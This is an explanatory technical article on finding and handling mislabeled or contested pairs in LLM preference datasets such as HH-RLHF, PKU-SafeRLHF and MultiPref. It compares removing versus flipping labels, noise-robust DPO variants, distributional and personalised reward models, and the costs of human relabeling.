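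- If only one to three models support the label and the pair comes from the harmless part, the program removes the pair, because the auditors often judged both responses bad there.
- The program keeps everything else, including cases that look subjective.

The first rule changes about 7% of the dataset and the second removes about 8%. The rules match the causes only loosely. Even in the first group, the auditors apparently did not disagree with every label they checked, so flipping the whole group probably introduces some new errors.

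Yeh and colleagues used DPO to train one Llama 3 8B model on the original data and another on the cleaned data, then had GPT-4o compare their answers to 100 prompts. The model trained on cleaned data won or tied 77% of the comparisons. Because ties count as successes, two equally good models would also score above 50%, but they would reach 77% only if 54 of the 100 comparisons were ties. With three other training methods, the model trained on cleaned data won or tied 71% to 73% of the comparisons.

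A separate reward model also scored the answers, and its scores give less support to the idea of matching the treatment to the cause:

| Treatment of HH-RLHF | Average reward |
|---|---|
| None | 5.30 |
| Remove labels that all eight models reject | 5.49 |
| Flip labels that all eight models reject | 6.00 |
| Remove labels that at least five models reject | 7.14 |
| Source-Aware Cleaning | 7.32 |
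| Flip labels that at least five models reject | 7.40 |

The crudest method, which flips about a quarter of all labels, scored slightly higher than Source-Aware Cleaning, even though it flips many labels that the audit attributed to differences in taste. The committee may be right about those labels more often than the audit suggests, or the scoring model may favor the same kinds of responses as the committee.

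### Removing labels or flipping them

A follow-up, *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025), compared 13 cleaning methods on four datasets. Its benchmark, PrefCleanBench, includes two methods that use GPT-4o to find bad labels, six that use reward models, and five that use simpler measures, such as prompt complexity. The datasets are HH-RLHF, HelpSteer2, UltraFeedback (labelled by GPT-4), and PKU-SafeRLHF (a safety dataset that people and AI labelled together).

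They again trained Llama 3 8B with DPO and scored its answers with a separate reward model. These are the average rewards when they removed or flipped the labels that most or all of a six-model committee rejected:

| Dataset | Uncleaned | Most reject: remove | Most reject: flip | All reject: remove | All reject: flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 6.001 | 7.287 | 7.010 | 6.278 | 6.842 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.109 | 4.253 | 4.028 | 4.050 | 4.020 |
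| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.318 | 8.478 | 3.179 | 3.273 | 3.201 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.509 | 6.834 | 5.458 | 5.211 | 5.371 |

Removing the labels that most of the committee rejected gave the best average reward of all 13 methods on every dataset. To find out why flipping those labels did worse, Yeh and Li read 50 rejected and 50 retained pairs from HelpSteer2. Many of the rejected pairs had poor prompts, such as a greeting, a vague question, or a request for product descriptions with no information about the products. The responses to these prompts were often generic or invented, so swapping the winner and the loser doesn't help.

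When every model in the committee rejects a label, flipping it scores higher than removing it on HH-RLHF and HelpSteer2, and slightly lower on the other two datasets. But only on HH-RLHF does flipping these labels beat leaving them alone, which fits what the audit of that dataset found about where mistakes are concentrated. If most of the labels in a group are wrong, flipping them recovers useful pairs that removal would discard. When only most of the models reject a label, differences in taste or a pair of bad responses are more likely explanations.

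The evidence for this pattern is weak, though. Flipping unanimously rejected labels also did better in the 2024 experiment on HH-RLHF (6.00 against 5.49). But in both papers, the advantage is smaller than the difference between their scores for the *uncleaned* dataset (5.30 and 6.00), even though both used the same base model and scoring model. For labels that most models reject, flipping did better on HH-RLHF in one paper and removing did better in the other.

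The evidence is stronger for removing labels that most of the committee rejects. Yeh and Li repeated the experiment with eight training algorithms, including DPO, and average reward rose in 30 of 32 cases. With four other base models, average reward always rose on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF but fell in five of eight cases on UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2. HelpSteer2 was heavily filtered before its release, so further filtering probably had less room to improve it.

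How much to remove is less clear. Yeh and Li recommend 20% to 30%, based on two methods that let them choose the share removed. In GPT-4o's comparisons, five of the eight combinations of method and dataset did best in that range. By average reward, only three did, and four did best at 10%, the smallest share tested.

They also suggest that a committee works better than a single judge because pairs with two harmful responses get mixed votes, which makes the committee more likely to remove them. If the votes on such pairs were random and independent, the committee would remove fewer of them than a single judge. The single judge would reject the label half the time, but more than half of six models would do so only 34% of the time, because a three-three split keeps the pair. A developer who wants to remove these pairs should check directly whether each response is acceptable.

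### When models clean the data and judge the result

In these experiments, reward models determine which labels to remove, and another reward model scores the assistant trained on the rest. If all of these models score long answers higher, removing labels that favour short answers will raise the assistant's score even if those labels were right.

As precautions, Yeh and Li used a scoring model that was not on the committee and repeated the scoring with two other reward models. Both additional models ranked removal by majority vote first on HH-RLHF and HelpSteer2, but on UltraFeedback one of them scored the uncleaned dataset above all 13 methods.

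The GPT-4o comparisons also test this circularity. GPT-4o compared each model trained on cleaned labels with the one trained on the original labels, on 200 prompts, using the same instructions it had used to find bad labels for two of the methods. If it simply favoured models trained on labels it had filtered, those two methods should have done best. But on HH-RLHF, removing the labels GPT-4o rejected gave a win-or-tie rate of only 49%, compared with 70.5% for removing those most of the committee rejected.

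The judges disagree most about PKU-SafeRLHF. Flipping the labels that most of the committee rejected cut the average reward from 6.318 to 3.179, yet GPT-4o judged the resulting model's answers at least as good as those of the model trained on the uncleaned labels 55% of the time. Removing only the unanimously rejected labels also halved the reward, but removing them along with many others produced the highest score in the table, 8.478. Label quality alone can't easily explain these results, so the gap between 8.478 and 3.179 is weak evidence against flipping.

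Yeh and Li compared human verdicts with GPT-4o's for one method, on 50 items from HH-RLHF. They report a "high" Cohen's kappa but don't give the number. This supports using GPT-4o as the judge there, but it doesn't test the reward scores or the other datasets. With 50 items, even a win rate of 70% in the human verdicts would have a margin of error of about 13 points.

### Losses that allow for wrong labels

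Developers can also leave the labels alone and change how training uses them. Robust DPO, which Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan proposed in 2024, assumes that a known share ε of labels are flipped at random. For each pair, it replaces the DPO loss with

[(1 − ε) × L(label as recorded) − ε × L(label reversed)] / (1 − 2ε)

where L is the ordinary loss. Over many pairs, the second term cancels the average effect of the flipped labels.

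For example, suppose ε is 0.2 and the model gives the truly better response a lead of 2 points. The ordinary loss is 0.13 if the label is right and 2.13 if it is flipped. The corrected losses are −0.54 and 2.79. Since 80% of the labels are right, the average corrected loss is 0.8 × (−0.54) + 0.2 × 2.79, or 0.13, the same as with clean labels. However, the corrected loss varies more between pairs, and this variation increases rapidly as ε approaches one half.

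The correction fails when labels disagree because people's preferences differ. If 70% of people prefer response A, 30% prefer B, and nobody makes a mistake, a developer might still set ε to 0.3 because 30% of labels differ from the majority. The corrected loss then treats every vote for B as a flipped vote for A and trains the model as if everyone preferred A.

Robust DPO did no better than ordinary DPO in two evaluations. Cao and colleagues tested both on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares answers with those of a reference model. With Mistral 7B, robust DPO had a length-adjusted win rate of 28.1%, against 28.5% for ordinary DPO. With Llama 3 8B, the rates were 37.3% and 40.8%. On PrefCleanBench's uncleaned data, robust DPO had a lower average reward than ordinary DPO on all four datasets. Removing the labels that most of the committee rejected raised robust DPO's scores, so the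 robust loss was not a substitute for cleaning.

One likely reason is that a single error rate is a poor description of real labels. Newer methods therefore estimate how reliable each label is. Cao and colleagues' RE-PO uses its confidence in a label, w, to mix the two directions:

w × L(label as recorded) + (1 − w) × L(label reversed)

A label with a confidence of 0.5 pulls the two scores together, and one with a confidence near zero counts as almost fully reversed. On MultiPref, which identifies its 227 annotators, this method raised the length-adjusted win rate of Llama 3 8B from 36.7% to 41.1%. The largest gain was for Mistral 7B on another dataset, where the win rate rose from 28.5% to 35.5%. It reached only about 31% when Cao and colleagues changed the starting estimate of reliability from 0.9 to 0.99 or 0.75.

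Cho and colleagues found no benefit from RE-PO when they ran it with fixed settings. Across 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, RE-PO won an average of 49.2% of comparisons with ordinary DPO, while their own method, PLC-DPO, won 60.5%. PLC-DPO estimates whether each label is right, flipped or effectively a tie, based on how strongly the model in training agrees with it compared with other recent pairs. Removing the option to treat labels as flipped lowered PLC-DPO's average on four benchmarks from 59.0% to 51.6%, while removing the tie option lowered it only to 57.6%.

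Both methods use the model being trained to judge its own training labels, so training can reinforce the model's early mistakes. Cho and colleagues delay the corrections until the model has trained normally for a while. When they removed that delay and a related safeguard, the average fell to 48.9%. PLC-DPO also barely responds to human disagreement. On MultiPref, the average weight it gave to "tie" was 0.08 when annotators were unanimous and 0.09 when they disagreed.

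With several labels per pair, a developer can estimate reliability from the annotators' votes instead. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) uses the Dawid-Skene method to infer each pair's "true" preference. It drops pairs whose inferred answer is a tie and gives split votes less weight. If annotators are equally reliable, a unanimous pair gets a weight of 0.88, a three-to-one split 0.59 and an even split 0.50. On MultiPref, this approach raised Llama 3 8B's length-adjusted win rate from 35.6% to 38.3%.

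Some of that gain may come from dropping contested pairs, because the method counted 29% of MultiPref pairs as ties, compared with 12% under ordinary voting. The method also improved most results on HelpSteer2, which doesn't identify its annotators. Huang and colleagues used each label's position in the list as a stand-in for the annotator, so the estimated "reliability" may not describe any one person.

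### Reward models that represent disagreement

All these losses assume that each pair has one correct answer. A distributional reward model instead predicts a range of scores for each response. Zhang and colleagues' version predicts a mean and a variance for each response, which give a bell curve of possible score differences between two responses. A difference within 0.5 of zero counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a clear preference. Training adjusts the curves until the share of the curve in each range matches the labels that several annotators gave.

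Suppose response A scores 0.3 higher than response B on average. If the standard deviation of the difference is 0.5, the model predicts that 60% of people will call a tie and fewer than 1% will have a clear preference. If the standard deviation is 2, it predicts that 27% will clearly prefer A and 18% will clearly prefer B. A Bradley-Terry model uses only the score difference, so it can't distinguish these two cases.

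Zhang and colleagues tested whether their models could identify pairs on which annotators clearly preferred opposite responses. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random contested pair as more divisive than a random pair on which people agree. On MultiPref, the new model scored 0.615 and a standard one scored 0.458. Both models were equally good at predicting which response people preferred.

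Guessing would score 0.5, so over a quarter of that gain only makes up for the standard model being worse than chance. An AUROC of 0.615 can help a developer decide which pairs need more labels, but it is too low for deleting pairs automatically. The model also doesn't identify why people disagree, because the predicted scores can spread just as widely when half the annotators miss a false claim as when annotators have different tastes.

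To serve people with different tastes, a reward model also needs information about the user:

P(user u prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A, u) − r(B, u))))

Here u can be a written profile, a list of stated criteria, or a set of numbers the model infers from the user's earlier choices. The same response can then score high for a user who wants detail and low for one who wants a quick answer.

Such a model needs many labels from each person. MultiPref averages about 184 per annotator, but PRISM has too few per person to estimate how much someone values length. Zhang and colleagues point out that earlier work on personalised reward models relied on simulated disagreements, where the researchers chose what users would disagree about. A user's preferences are easier to infer when they are simulated to be consistent.

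Personalisation can also preserve mistakes. If a user keeps choosing answers with invented citations, the model will learn that this user likes them. Developers can reduce this risk by letting the user's profile affect tone, length and format, but not factual accuracy.

### Should developers remove contested pairs?

Developers who filter contested pairs get more consistent training data, and PrefCleanBench suggests that removing doubtful labels usually improves the assistant. But a filter can't distinguish a mistake from an unusual preference, so it may remove minority views along with the errors, as Yeh and Li themselves warn. Keeping every label is also a problem because some judgments, such as the inconsistent scores for greetings in PRISM, reflect no preference, and keeping them for the sake of diversity doesn't protect anyone's views.

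Filters also differ in what they remove, and some favour the majority. Suppose a dataset has 100 similar pairs with one label each. Annotators prefer the concise answer in 70 pairs and the detailed answer in 30. All of these preferences are real, but the committee always prefers the concise answer.

| Treatment | Labels for concise | Labels for detailed | Score gap the labels imply |
|---|---|---|---|
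| Keep every label | 70 | 30 | 0.85 |
| Remove labels the committee rejects | 70 | 0 | No upper limit |
| Flip labels the committee rejects | 100 | 0 | No upper limit |
| Remove all 100 pairs | 0 | 0 | None |

With one label per pair, as in HH-RLHF, a committee can only remove or flip individual labels. Doing so deletes the minority's choices, keeps the majority's, and makes the reward model more certain than the annotators were. Pan and colleagues' training method carries a similar risk because it ignores the samples whose labels fit worst with those of similar samples, and labels that reflect a rare but settled preference will often fit badly.

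When a dataset has several labels per pair, a developer can remove the whole contested pair, which doesn't favour either side. This may treat the minority better than keeping the pair, since a standard reward model trained on all 100 labels still learns to score the concise answer higher. But removing the pair doesn't give the minority the detailed answers it wants, because the model needs information about the user to do that.

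The benchmark results can't settle the dispute, because each automatic judge gives one verdict for all users. If cleaning the labels pleases 70% of users and annoys 30%, the average score may well rise. A fairer test would ask people to compare assistants trained with and without the contested labels, and would report the results separately for those who had given minority labels.

Until someone runs that test, it is better to return a sample of the contested comparisons to their annotators before filtering any. If most annotators stand by their choices, the developer should keep the labels and record who gave them. If their choices look random, removing the pairs loses little. A developer who needs one rule for everyone, as in some safety decisions, should set it openly instead of letting the filtering determine it.

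### Who should give a second label, and when

Screening with models costs little compared with human labeling. Yeh and Li estimate that a six-model committee can process HH-RLHF in under six hours on four GPUs, and that GPT-4o can do it for about $350.

To spend human time well, Yeh and colleagues suggest that annotators recheck any label that all the reward models reject, and that extra annotators judge the pairs on which the models disagree with one another. These are rough costs for the 160,800 training pairs in HH-RLHF at a dollar per label, the low end of Lambert's estimate:

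| Policy | New labels | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One recheck where all eight models reject the label | 11,400 | $11,400 |
| Three new labels where five to seven models reject it | 90,000 | $90,000 |
| Three new labels wherever the models disagree | 269,000 | $269,000 |
| Three new labels for every pair | 482,000 | $482,000 |

The models disagree on more than half of the dataset, so following the second suggestion in full would be expensive. Collecting two new labels first, and a third only if they differ, would save money. When annotators choose between two responses, this always gives the same majority as collecting three labels at once. If two annotators agree 73% of the time, it takes an average of 2.27 labels per pair.

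The original annotator is the best person to recheck a suspected slip, preferably within days, while they are still on the project. A disputed fact needs someone with the time and knowledge to check it. If the right answer depends on what the user wanted, the person who wrote the prompt should judge it. For questions of taste, the developer needs several people who resemble the assistant's users.

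Part of the budget should still go to randomly chosen pairs, because the models won't flag a mistake that they share with the annotator.
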